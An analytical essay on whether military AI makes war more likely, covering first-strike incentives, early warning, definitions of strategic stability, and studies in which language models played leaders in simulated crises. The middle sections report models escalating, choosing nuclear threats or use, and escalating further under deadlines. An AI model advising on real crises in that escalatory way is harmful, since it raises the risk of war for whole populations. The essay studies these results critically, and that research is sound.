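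Militaries in the western Pacific already have a strong incentive to shoot early. CNAS explains that a smaller navy may become the larger one within minutes by firing a surprise salvo of missiles. China's land-based missiles would probably be much more effective if they caught American aircraft on the ground and ships in port. These pressures exist without AI and arise in conventional war, so stability matters well before anyone considers using a nuclear weapon.

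Autonomous systems can make it harder to know what a government intended. If an uncrewed boat fires on a patrol, the other side must decide whether the cause was an order from the capital, a malfunction or a rule that an engineer wrote months earlier. Even without firing, an uncrewed boat can inflame a crisis by crossing a border. Human crews also exceed their orders, as Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge, so the difference is one of degree. But a captain can usually explain his actions to his superiors within hours, and they can pass the explanation to the other side.

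Software that decides how far to escalate poses a further danger. A human officer can understand an instruction to defend disputed waters without starting a war, but Horowitz and Scharre wrote in early 2021 that even the most advanced AI could not. That part of their argument has dated, because current language models can interpret such loose instructions. Still, interpreting an instruction in a test is easier than applying it well in a naval standoff.

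Their point about recalling a machine still holds. Armed forces want autonomy partly so that a vehicle can keep operating when it loses contact, but then nobody can tell it about a ceasefire. In 1815, British and American armies fought the Battle of New Orleans after their governments had signed a peace treaty, because the news had not arrived. Horowitz and Scharre also note that AI pilots in simulated dogfights have used riskier tactics than people. Human pilots may fight less well because they are afraid, but fear also gives them a reason to turn back.

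One possible defence of delegation comes from Schelling, who argued that a threat of all-out war becomes more believable if the final decision is partly outside the threatener's control. His extreme example was a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day until the enemy gives in, and each spin could start a war. A machine that its owners cannot recall resembles this box. But the box works only if the enemy knows about it and understands the odds. Governments keep the rules in their military software secret, so delegation may raise the risk of war without deterring the enemy.

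The fear of falling behind can lead to rushed deployment. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that competitive pressure may have hastened the introduction of poison gas in the First World War. In the Second World War, Germany diverted money from proven weapons to jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, which matured only after the war. In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre described military spending on AI as modest, but they feared, as Scharre had in 2019, that rivals would cut corners on testing. Hegseth's January 2026 memo is much closer to that fear than to the modest spending they described. Rushed deployment also connects the safety and stability tests, since a poorly tested system is more likely to have an accident that a rival mistakes for an attack.

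### How it could make war less likely

AI could also make a first strike less attractive, for example by improving warning. If the victim can see an attack coming, it can get its bombers into the air and its submarines out to sea, and more of them will survive to retaliate. This raises the attacker's *F*. Software that compares signals from several kinds of sensor could filter out false alarms that would fool an operator watching only one.

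Training such software is difficult because there are no examples of a large nuclear attack to learn from. Another problem is that when attacks are rare, even an accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the chance of an attack on any day of a crisis is 1 in 1,000, and a system detects 99% of attacks but also gives a false alarm on 1% of quiet days. When the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is only about 9%, so a government with a threshold of 20% will wait.

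If AI reduces false alarms to one quiet day in 1,000, the chance that an alarm is real rises to about 50%. Alarms are now much rarer but more credible, so the government, with its threshold of 0.2, will strike when one sounds. A government with a threshold of 0.6 would wait in both cases. Schelling also noted that some improvements in warning could lead a government to accept a higher risk of false alarms than before. Better warning is therefore safest for a state whose forces can survive an attack without acting on the warning.

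Better information of other kinds could lower *p*. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that AI might make military power much easier to assess, so that governments could foresee the outcome of a war and avoid fighting it. They also consider the opposite possibility, because capabilities that depend on software are harder to judge from outside. Schelling drew a similar lesson from President Eisenhower's 1955 "open skies" proposal for mutual aerial inspection, which was that a government that isn't planning a surprise attack should want its enemy to see that it isn't. Software that checked every day whether a rival's bombers were still parked and unarmed could calm both sides. But images showing that a missile launcher is at rest also show where it is.

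Uncrewed vehicles may make some clashes less likely to escalate. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump called off a retaliatory attack, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In March 2023 a Russian military aircraft collided with an American MQ-9 drone, which crashed in the Black Sea, and the United States did not retaliate with force. Either president would have found it harder to show restraint if a crew had died.

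But governments may send drones where they would not risk a pilot, and rivals may be more willing to shoot down a drone than a piloted aircraft. Incidents could become more frequent but less serious. Whether that is an improvement depends partly on how leaders react, which researchers have studied in wargames.

AI could also help governments check whether a rival is keeping an agreement. American and Russian inspectors stopped visiting each other's nuclear bases in 2020, which made remote monitoring more important. In 2021 researchers in California found about 120 new missile silos in the Chinese desert by studying commercial satellite images. Software can search far more images than a small team can and flag new construction within days.

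This matters most when the agreed limits are low. By Schelling's reasoning, a few hidden missiles make little difference between two large forces but could be decisive between two small ones. Better monitoring could therefore make deeper cuts less risky. It would help much less with an agreement about AI itself, because satellite images can't show whether a drone is autonomous.

### Who argues from stability

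Su and colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) explain why the legal test adds little in the nuclear case. Most proposals for governing military AI require compliance with IHL, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers it extremely doubtful that anyone could ever use nuclear weapons lawfully. If nearly every nuclear attack would be illegal, a rule requiring compliance doesn't help a government identify which uses of AI make one more likely. Su and colleagues suggest that states instead draw red lines around ways of integrating AI into nuclear forces that could encourage conflict or escalation. They also want governments to look beyond keeping a "human in the loop" and consider how AI in conventional weapons affects nuclear risks.

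Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association agrees that human control over nuclear launches is necessary but not sufficient. A president may personally authorise a launch based on distorted information. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to discuss automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear escalation. He also wants them to abandon plans for prompt nuclear retaliation, which would give leaders more time to decide, whatever software they use.

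Chinese officials have made stability part of their public position. In a 2021 paper on military AI, they wrote that states should never use the technology to start a war or pursue hegemony. They opposed using an advantage in AI to undermine other countries' sovereignty and territorial security, and urged major powers not to seek absolute military advantage. They also warned about miscalculation, escalation and damage to strategic stability. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Biden both stressed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

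Russian officials invoke strategic stability mainly against American missile defence. In a joint statement of May 2025, Russia and China criticised the planned "Golden Dome" shield for ignoring the link between offensive and defensive arms. This reasoning fits the first-strike model well, because a shield that could not stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survived a first strike, which would lower *F* for its owner. Russia's 2020 policy on nuclear deterrence also lists strike drones and precise conventional weapons among the dangers it must counter. In UN talks on autonomous weapons, however, Russian diplomats have argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, which in effect applies only the legal test to Russia's own drones.

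These positions are self-interested. A state that expects to be behind in AI benefits from a principle against seeking superiority, and China is developing its own network for tracking submarines. But the fears may be sincere, and a stability test has to account for a rival's fears even when they are exaggerated. Even American officials who dismiss the complaints as propaganda need to know how Russian and Chinese commanders might act on them.

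### Stability as a moral duty

Some scholars come to stability from ethics rather than nuclear strategy. The just war tradition has long covered when a state may go to war and how it may fight. In *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, scholars at Georgetown University and the University of Iowa apply a newer branch, *jus ante bellum*, which covers how a state may prepare for war. They accept that states may develop AI-enabled weapons to protect their people, but argue that a state must prepare in ways that minimise the risk of an unjust war and of unjust conduct in any war.

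They derive two duties from this. Before deploying an AI-enabled weapon, a state must test it rigorously and review whether it can comply with international law. The state must also try to avoid triggering a security dilemma, in which other states feel threatened and rush to deploy similar weapons without enough testing. The second duty means that a rival's perception of the weapon matters ethically, even if the rival is mistaken about its purpose.

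They give several reasons to think AI will make the dilemma worse. States can't observe each other's software, and any estimate of a rival's capabilities soon goes out of date. AI also has so many uses that no government can easily tell what another is doing with it, and states have little shared experience with AI-enabled weapons to base limits on. Finally, a government may believe that machines operating faster than people would give the first attacker a decisive advantage.

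Some of their advice is surprisingly easy to follow. They want governments to stop claiming that AI will give them overwhelming superiority and to stop declaring an arms race, while making clear that they can defend themselves. Hegseth's January memo does badly by this standard. They also recommend confidence-building measures, such as sharing general information about how a state tests its weapons.

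Someone who thinks law and ethics are enough can welcome all of this, because it makes stability part of ethics and removes the need for another test. It would also improve on the responsible-use frameworks. But the duty is mostly about how states develop weapons and whether others will rush to copy them. A rival that feared a submarine-tracking network might put its missiles on higher alert instead of fielding an untested network of its own. To cover that case, the duty would also have to address whether the owner should build the network at all.

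## Evidence on whether military AI makes escalation more likely

In theory, AI could make war more or less likely. Researchers can't test this directly by running the same real crisis twice, once with AI and once without, so they have put language models in charge of invented countries, run simulated crises with human players, and looked at recent wars.

The language-model games, which get most of the press coverage, test only what a model would choose or advise. A leading argument for a stability test is that AI could expose a rival's nuclear forces, and the games don't test that.

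### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which copies of the same model ran eight invented nations that interacted for 14 turns of one day each. The nations could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models from three starting points (peace, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times. They scored a de-escalating action at −2, posturing at 4, non-violent escalation at 12, violent escalation at 28 and nuclear escalation at 60.

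All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. In simulations that started from peace, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never chose a nuclear action. About 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear, an average of more than one per simulation. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time, so safety training evidently matters a great deal.

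The scoring makes escalation easy to find, because a nation needs six de-escalating actions to cancel one non-violent escalation. GPT-4 averaged nearly 10 points in the scenario that began peacefully, without committing any violence. Rivera and colleagues also tried two other ways of scoring and describe the study as a proof of concept.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported much more nuclear escalation in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War superpowers, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from it. They chose from 30 options, described in words, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

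Both players engaged in "nuclear signalling" in 95% of games, which meant at least announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The next steps were moving tactical weapons forward, carrying out a nuclear test and threatening the opponent's forces. None of these steps is an attack. Payne also reports, as a separate figure, that 95% of games reached tactical nuclear use. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

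| Model | Nuclear signalling or higher | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The figures for tactical use may be slightly too high. Payne ranks a threat against the enemy's cities above a limited nuclear strike, so the figures may include players who only made the threat. All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level and the simulation's random accidents raised it.

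The percentage of games that include nuclear use also looks more alarming than the percentage of choices to use nuclear weapons. The two players in Payne's games made about 31 choices in total, on average. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 47% of games that long would include at least one use.

The rules also favoured escalation. The player who chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. No model ever chose any of the eight concession options, which Payne calls "somewhat alarming", but a concession was usually a losing move. In one scenario, players were told in the prompt that whoever struck first would "likely survive and dominate" and that success required decisive nuclear action. In the first-strike model, this makes *p* high and *F* low, so the calculation favours striking. This was the scenario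 in which Gemini deliberately chose all-out war.

Payne's most useful finding is that GPT-5.2 escalated further in games with a deadline. Without a deadline, its median peak escalation was the forward deployment of tactical weapons, and it lost every game against another model. With a deadline, its median peak was above a threat to destroy cities, and it won 75% of its games. The two groups of games used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, a tester who saw only the games without a deadline would have concluded that the model was very restrained.

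In Payne's game, the models de-escalated after only 25% of their opponents' nuclear-level moves. This could mean that the models are bad at deterrence, or that the rules penalized backing down too heavily. No people played, so the results cannot show whether models escalate more than people would.

### A larger test with real countries

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI asked models for a single decision at a time. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which real country was making the decision and asked eight models each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. Serving military officers reviewed some of the scenarios and judged all of those valid, but did not answer the questions themselves.

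On escalation, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons. They chose one of the two nuclear options in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and almost all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose not to escalate most often, in 58% of answers, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use.

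This is far less nuclear use than in Payne's games, although GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. The models in Jensen and colleagues' study answered separate questions and had no opponent to beat. The different results are a good reason not to treat either set of figures as a measure of a model's natural tendency to escalate.

The answers were also inconsistent. All five attempts produced the same answer for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers asking the same question might therefore get different recommendations, one to threaten nuclear attack and the other to negotiate. This inconsistency is a failure of technical safety and a possible danger to stability. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, though, since Gemini was the most consistent model on the escalation prompts.

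Changing the country the models advised affected how often they chose nuclear options more than adding alarming language did. They chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike had no significant effect on five of the eight models. The largest increase was 8 percentage points, for DeepSeek.

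An earlier test, CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, seems to show the opposite. All eight models gave more escalatory advice to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia. Both results may be right, because the tests used different models and questions, and only the later one was about nuclear weapons. But anyone who had planned around the earlier result would not have expected the later one.

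### Does escalation come from the model or the game?

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, tried to reproduce the escalation and at first couldn't. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in which AI players set their own goals and wrote their own moves. The players avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. They avoided war again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use occurred only when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

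League and Dawson suggest that the goals written into a game cause the escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, propose that the cause is the training data, which has far more writing on coercion and deterrence than on how to calm a crisis. Payne attributes it more to the models themselves and how their training shapes them. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that they can't settle the question. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, changing only whether the players have an assigned goal and whether they choose from a menu.

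Other experiments suggest that small changes in design matter. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple changes any user could make substantially reduced escalation in an earlier study's wargame. *The Prompt War* (2025) argues that long games between AI players are too complex to reveal what drives a decision. It instead uses a survey-style experiment that varies seven facts about a possible military intervention, such as expected casualties and the chance of victory. High domestic support and a high chance of victory did most to make the models favour intervening.

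If goals do cause the escalation, that is only partly reassuring, because a military that asks a model to plan an operation will tell it what to achieve. In that respect, League and Dawson's third version is the most realistic. Staff would then need to be careful about how they write their instructions, and a developer could not certify a model as safe for crisis planning without knowing what the user intended to ask.

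League and Dawson argue that running a game many more times does not remove bias, because every run has the same bias. In their Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened, which suggests that the models sometimes reproduce historical events instead of responding to the situation. No war has involved nuclear strikes by both sides, so nobody can check a model's choices in such a war against real ones.

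The models also change faster than researchers can study them. Rivera and colleagues tested models that developers have long since replaced, and Payne expected newer versions to soon replace the ones he tested. The older results are still useful evidence of how much training and instructions can matter, but they are weak evidence about any model a military might buy now.

### Experiments with people

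*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., RAND, 2020) describes a wargame set in East Asia in which human players commanded forces that relied heavily on autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation, and players signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy they allowed. The escalation supports the worry that machines will leave people too little time to think, but a single game can show only that such escalation is possible, not how often to expect it.

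CSIS got a different result in crisis games in early 2023. One of the researchers, Yasir Atalan, also worked on the nuclear benchmark. *Algorithmic Stability* explains that the players had at least ten years of national-security experience, and that the organisers varied how much the players knew about a rival's use of AI. This made no observable difference to the players' strategies. The games are good evidence that merely learning of a rival's AI does not make experienced people reckless, but they did not test whether relying on AI advice does.

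In wargames that Erik Lin-Greenberg published in 2022, national-security professionals retaliated less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft. This is consistent with the restraint American presidents showed after losing drones in 2019 and 2023. But Lin-Greenberg also found that people were more willing to send drones on risky missions.

Automation can make a threat more persuasive. For *Out of the Loop Again*, Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed British members of parliament and the public about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia. Respondents found a nuclear threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when an automated system would carry it out. This is some evidence for Schelling's idea that giving up control can strengthen a threat. The result is also troubling because it gives governments a reason to build such systems, though a real rival would first have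 to believe the system existed.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how models and teams of national-security experts, 214 people in all, handled the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and models often agreed on the general approach, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices changed with the instructions. The game had no nuclear options, and the models replaced the human players rather than advising them.

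In the closest recent experiment on taking advice from AI, researchers asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify military targets with help from either an algorithm or a human analyst in May 2025. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. The cadets' trust in AI seemed better matched to its strengths and weaknesses than the public's. This result is mildly reassuring about automation bias, but a cadet identifying a target in a survey is under much less pressure than a president who has been told that missiles are on their way.

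The most useful experiment would randomly give some teams of experienced officials AI advice during a crisis and compare their decisions with those of teams without it. In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues still left to future work the question of whether models' tendencies change people's decisions. Until someone runs such an experiment, it is mostly an assumption that a government would make a threat because a model recommended it. Officials might reject an extreme recommendation but accept a moderately aggressive one that they would never have thought of themselves.

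### What recent wars show

No simulation reproduces the fear, politics and confusion of a real war. But real wars are poor experiments because so many things change at once, and governments keep secret most of what their software recommended. Observers can also easily mistake faster attacks for escalation. Software that helps an army attack twice as many targets increases the intensity of a war, but doesn't necessarily bring in another state or make nuclear use more likely.

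Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bomber bases is the nearest thing to a test of what happens when AI-assisted weapons hit nuclear forces. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service used 117 drones smuggled into Russia by lorry to attack bases for long-range bombers, some of which can carry nuclear weapons. The service said software could guide a drone that lost its signal. Under its published nuclear policy, Russia can consider nuclear use after an attack that would disrupt its ability to retaliate, but it responded with heavy conventional strikes.

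The attack is therefore evidence against the idea that any AI-assisted strike on nuclear forces will set off nuclear escalation. It is only weak evidence against the first-strike model, because Russia had little reason to fear that it was about to lose its second-strike force. Russia still had its missile submarines and land-based missiles, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up with.

In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Poland. Polish leaders called the incursion deliberate, while Russia denied having planned to hit targets there. NATO aircraft shot down some of the drones, and the allies consulted but did not attack Russia. There is no public evidence that AI guided the drones across the border, but the incident shows that governments can disagree about the purpose of an uncrewed incursion without going to war.

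The war in Gaza is better evidence about the pace of attacks than about escalation between states, because Israel's main opponent there was Hamas. The fighting did spread, and Iran fired directly at Israel in April 2024 after Israel bombed an Iranian diplomatic compound in Damascus. No public evidence shows that AI selected the compound as a target or encouraged Israel's leaders to attack it.

The use of AI is clearer in the 2026 war with Iran. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks that the Pentagon had used it to support intelligence analysis and planning. The American and Israeli governments had already decided to start the war when Maven contributed to the bombing, so that contribution affected how the war was fought. AI might still have affected the decision by making a quick victory look more achievable, or made Iran retaliate more widely because so many targets were hit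 at once. Testing either possibility would require records of what leaders on both sides expected. The Minab school strike was a serious error, but it happened after the war had started, so it cannot show whether a similar error would start one.

India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, used large numbers of drones when they fought for four days in May 2025, but they agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association warns that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting plans could attack nuclear-related infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation, and writes that India "launched such an attack" in that war. He offers no evidence that AI played a part. India did hit Nur Khan air base, but accounts generally attribute the damage to missiles. The strike was dangerous, with or without AI, because the base is close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear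 weapons.

None of these four wars shows that AI caused escalation between states, but they are too few to show that it won't. Even if all four counted as independent trials with no nuclear escalation, the 95% upper bound on the rate of nuclear escalation would be about 53% per war. They also provide little evidence about AI in nuclear command because, in Scharre and Depp's view, the Pentagon has given that use a lower priority than planning, intelligence and office work.

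### What would count against the claim

Some analysts who run such simulations think the alarm has gone too far. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* reports that models rarely moved straight to all-out nuclear war and that the most common outcomes were stalemate, pauses or coercive bargaining. It draws similar conclusions from tabletop exercises. These findings are a fair reply to alarmist headlines, but they are less reassuring about stability, because some runs still involved nuclear weapons, and even their limited use would be the worst crisis in decades.

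Atalan and his co-authors on the nuclear benchmark are more cautious. They would not call it a bias when a model gives North Korea and the United States different advice, because the two states have different nuclear policies. They also warn against judging a model on a single run or assuming that its behaviour in a crisis predicts its views on arms control. GLM-4.7 and Gemini seemed hawkish when they declined to cooperate with arms control about 70% of the time, but they could only choose between cooperating and refusing. When the researchers let models reject the listed options on a small sample of questions, all 14 rejections on arms control came with a proposal to cooperate on conditions.

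These criticisms weaken the claim that language models are inherently warlike, but they do not show that the models are safe to consult in a crisis. Atalan and his co-authors say they do not support using the models for nuclear decisions.

Several results would count more directly against the claim that AI advice is destabilising. If experts answered the benchmark's scenarios and chose nuclear threats as often as the models did, the models' rates would look much less alarming. If escalation disappeared in League and Dawson's proposed experiment whenever the players had no assigned goal, Payne's results would mostly reflect the design of his game. The strongest evidence would be randomised crisis games in which officials with AI advice escalated no more than officials without it. That result would have to hold with several models and under time pressure, which is when GPT-5.2's behaviour changed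 most.

None of these results would show whether tracking a rival's missile submarines is destabilising. That evidence would have to come from how rivals behave. If a rival knew that a tracking network worked but neither raised its alert levels nor built more missiles, the case for a stability test would be much weaker.

Chris McGuire, a former US official, told ChinaTalk that AI would be "hugely beneficial" to early warning. The most useful evidence for or against this claim would be a record of false alarms before and after a state introduced AI, and of how long its officials took to dismiss each one. Governments have good reasons to keep such records secret, so outsiders may never see them.

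## Why "stabilising" is hard to define and measure

Analysts disagree about what "stabilising" means, so they would disagree about which systems are stabilising even if governments published their false-alarm records. In the late 1950s, American strategists borrowed the term for nuclear policy from elementary physics, where a system in stable equilibrium returns to it after a disturbance.

In his foreword to *Strategic Stability*, a collection of essays edited by Colby and Gerson (2013), Thomas Schelling writes that during the Cold War "we all knew what we meant" by the term: neither superpower should be able to destroy the other's retaliatory forces in a surprise attack. By 2013 there were more nuclear powers, in more unequal relationships, and he found it difficult even to count the term's meanings. In the opening chapter, Gerson adds that experts don't agree on what contributes to stability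 or how to measure it.

### Rival meanings

*Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) reports three common uses of the term "strategic stability", as described by Edward Warner, a Pentagon representative in the New START treaty talks. The narrowest is the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build up a nuclear force. A broader one is the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states. The broadest is a regional or global environment in which states have peaceful and harmonious relations.

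Acton prefers a narrower definition than any of these, calling a deterrence relationship stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to change its force posture for fear that the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. Chivvis, Radin and colleagues, in *Strengthening Strategic Stability with Russia*, use the term for the probability of a strategic nuclear exchange, which makes stability a matter of degree.

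A conventional weapon can meet Acton's definition of stability but fail Warner's narrowest one. Suppose a state's autonomous drones could defeat a rival's army within a week but could not reach its nuclear forces. The rival would have no new reason to fear a nuclear attack, so the drones would pass Acton's test. But a government facing total defeat might use a nuclear weapon to stop the war, so the drones would fail Warner's. Acton deliberately excludes this danger because it needs a different remedy. Better-protected missiles and crisis hotlines help a state that fears a first strike, but a state that relies on nuclear threats because its army is weak needs a better conventional balance.

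The network that can track a rival's missile submarines can also be stabilising under one of the broader definitions but not under another. Acton notes that some American strategists want adversaries to worry about a disarming strike, because this would make them less willing to start any war. Suppose that without the network, two states have a 10% chance of a conventional war over a decade, and any such war has a 5% chance of becoming nuclear, so the overall chance of nuclear war is 0.5%. If fear of the network halves the chance of a conventional war but doubles the chance that one becomes nuclear, the overall chance of nuclear war is still 0.5%.

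The table applies each meaning to both systems, using these invented figures for the network and assuming that the drones also discourage war.

| Meaning of stability | Submarine-tracking network | Drones that could win a conventional war |
|---|---|---|
| No reason to change posture for fear of a nuclear first strike | Fails | Pass |
| No incentive to use nuclear weapons first or build more | Fails | Fail, if the loser might use a nuclear weapon |
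| Low probability of a strategic nuclear exchange | No change | Depends on how many wars they prevent |
| No armed conflict between nuclear-armed states | Passes | Pass |
| Peaceful and harmonious relations | Probably fails | Probably fail |

Governments rarely say which meaning they have in mind. Acton counted 49 uses of "stable" and related words in the main text of the 2010 US Nuclear Posture Review, which never defined them. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, has complained about missile defences, which fits a narrow meaning of stability, and about imbalances in conventional forces, which fits only a broader one. Many Chinese scholars think that stability requires balance and symmetry, and therefore that the concept cannot apply directly to China's relationship with a much stronger United States. Chinese officials still appeal to it regularly.

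These differences affect diplomacy. McDowell (2025) writes in *Stability by Any Other Name* that a decade of American and Russian dialogue on strategic stability made little progress, and that the two governments still disagreed about which subjects it should cover. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, an assistant secretary of state said in February 2026 that the United States had nevertheless proposed multilateral "strategic stability talks".

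Christopher Ford, another contributor to Colby and Gerson's book, has argued for years for a broader definition, most recently in New Paradigms Forum's *Restoring Strategic Stability in the Euro-Atlantic Area*. A broad definition better describes what people want from international politics, but it works badly as a test for weapons. Nearly any weapon fails if the standard is harmony, while the absence of war is a standard that nearly any weapon can meet if its owner claims that it deters. Officials could apply Acton's definition, though they would need another way to deal with conventional weapons like the drones.

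### Capabilities that both protect and threaten

Agreeing on a definition would not settle most cases, because the same capability can make its owner safer and its rival more afraid. In the 1970s, American officials feared that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy America's land-based missiles in their silos. They responded with the MX, a larger missile with ten warheads. Under one plan, the Air Force would have moved 200 MX missiles among some 4,500 shelters so that an attacker wouldn't know where to aim.

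Missiles that can survive an attack are stabilising, but the MX was also accurate enough to threaten Soviet silos. Kaplan recalls in *The MX, All It Touched Off Was a Debate* that many arms analysts called it "destabilizing" for that reason. In 1979, the Federation of American Scientists warned in *Both Hawks and Doves Should Insist on Reductions of MIRVed ICBMs* that each side would have a reason to fire first for fear of firing last. If an attacker aims two warheads at each silo, 40 missiles with ten warheads each can threaten 200 silos. If each missile carries only one warhead, the attacker must use at least one missile for every missile destroyed. The federation therefore wanted both countries to give up land-based missiles with several warheads.

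The shelters had a similar drawback, because the empty ones that helped hide a few missiles could also hold more. The physicist Richard Garwin told Congress that if the Soviet Union built such a system too, it could fill the empty shelters with another thousand missiles within weeks of leaving an arms treaty.

Ordinary precautions can also be both stabilising and destabilising. In August 1978 two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American east coast, and the United States put five bomber bases on higher alert and dispersed aircraft from them. Dispersed bombers are harder to destroy, but a government would also disperse them before attacking. Acton adds that dispersing weapons can make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. Software that helped an air force disperse in half the time would increase both the protection of its bombers and the adversary's alarm.

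How much alarm a capability causes depends on what the rival believes, and outsiders may take decades to learn what that was. Nikita Khrushchev was content with a small force of long-range missiles until early 1962, when he learned that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike the previous summer. Acton thinks this discovery helped persuade him to put missiles in Cuba. An American official reviewing the plan in 1961 might well have judged it harmless to stability because it added no weapons. Thirty years after a NATO exercise in November 1983, Acton could say only that the Soviet Union "may have" put some of its nuclear forces on alert.

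A rival's behaviour is better evidence of what it fears than its statements are. If it knew that its complaints could stop a weapon, it would have good reason to complain about every weapon. A government that spends billions on better hiding places for its missiles is probably worried about their survival, though this evidence appears only after the damage to stability has begun.

### India's objection to a regional balance

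People also disagree about which starting point to measure a change from. On 2 November 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted a resolution on conventional arms control sponsored by Pakistan and Belarus. The vote was 180 to 2, with India and Israel against. According to Mint's *Why did India and Israel oppose Pakistan-backed arms control resolution at UN?*, the sponsors want states to pursue conventional arms control mainly within regions and to agree on the lowest possible levels of arms and forces.

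The Indian delegate, Anmol Sher Bedi, replied that security concerns extend beyond narrowly defined regions and that "the notion of preserving balance in a region or a subregion appears unrealistic". India also voted separately against a paragraph that mentioned proposals for South Asia. Indian Defense News' *180–2* (2026) reports that India has taken this position for nearly 30 years and does not accept the idea of a conventional balance in South Asia.

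Bedi did not name China, but India and China dispute their border and fought a war over it in 1962. Suppose, for illustration, that China could send 100 brigades against India and Pakistan could send 50. If India keeps 100 brigades to match China, it has twice as many as Pakistan. If it cuts to 50 to match Pakistan, it has half as many as China. It needs 150 to match both at once, which is three times what Pakistan has. So no size of Indian army would look balanced to all three countries.

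An AI surveillance system would raise the same problem. India could buy one to watch the Himalayas and say it was catching up with China, while Pakistan worried that India could use it to watch Pakistani brigades instead. To judge whether the system upset the balance, an assessor would first have to decide which balance mattered, which is close to taking a side.

Pakistan's concern has some basis. The war of May 2025 killed about 70 people, and Geo News' *Pakistan's arms-control agenda advances as UN body adopts four resolutions* reports General Sahir Shamshad Mirza's warning that India and Pakistan lack channels for managing a crisis. But a regional limit would also suit Pakistan, because India has the larger military and would probably have to cut more. The sponsors say that states with larger military capabilities have a "special responsibility" to promote agreements.

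The lopsided vote overstates the agreement. Indian officials say the United States voted against the central paragraph, and Russia and most EU members were among those who abstained on it. In 2024, India cast the only vote against a similar text, according to India Today NE's *India sole country to vote against Pakistan's resolution on conventional arms control*. The dispute is about conventional arms in general, not AI, but it suggests that rivals would be hard to persuade to accept a stability test that relied on the word "balance".

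### Effects that change with time

Acton treats crisis stability and arms-race stability as one problem on different timescales. A state that fears for its nuclear forces can use them within minutes, put them on alert within hours, move existing weapons within months or build new ones over several years. The same system may be reassuring on one timescale and dangerous on another.

Whether a plan is stabilising can depend on the year, as the MX plan again shows. Garwin pointed out that the shelters would give significant protection only once the Air Force had built more than half of them, and he expected full capability in about 1990. If the missiles arrived before the shelters, they would seriously threaten Soviet silos for several years while being easy targets themselves.

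Upgrades can also change whether a weapon is stabilising. Acton argues that missile submarines were particularly stabilising for most of the Cold War because they could survive an attack but their missiles were too inaccurate to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces. In the Cold War's final years, the missiles became accurate enough to do so. The submarines' owner had to develop and flight-test new missiles to achieve this, so its rival had some warning.

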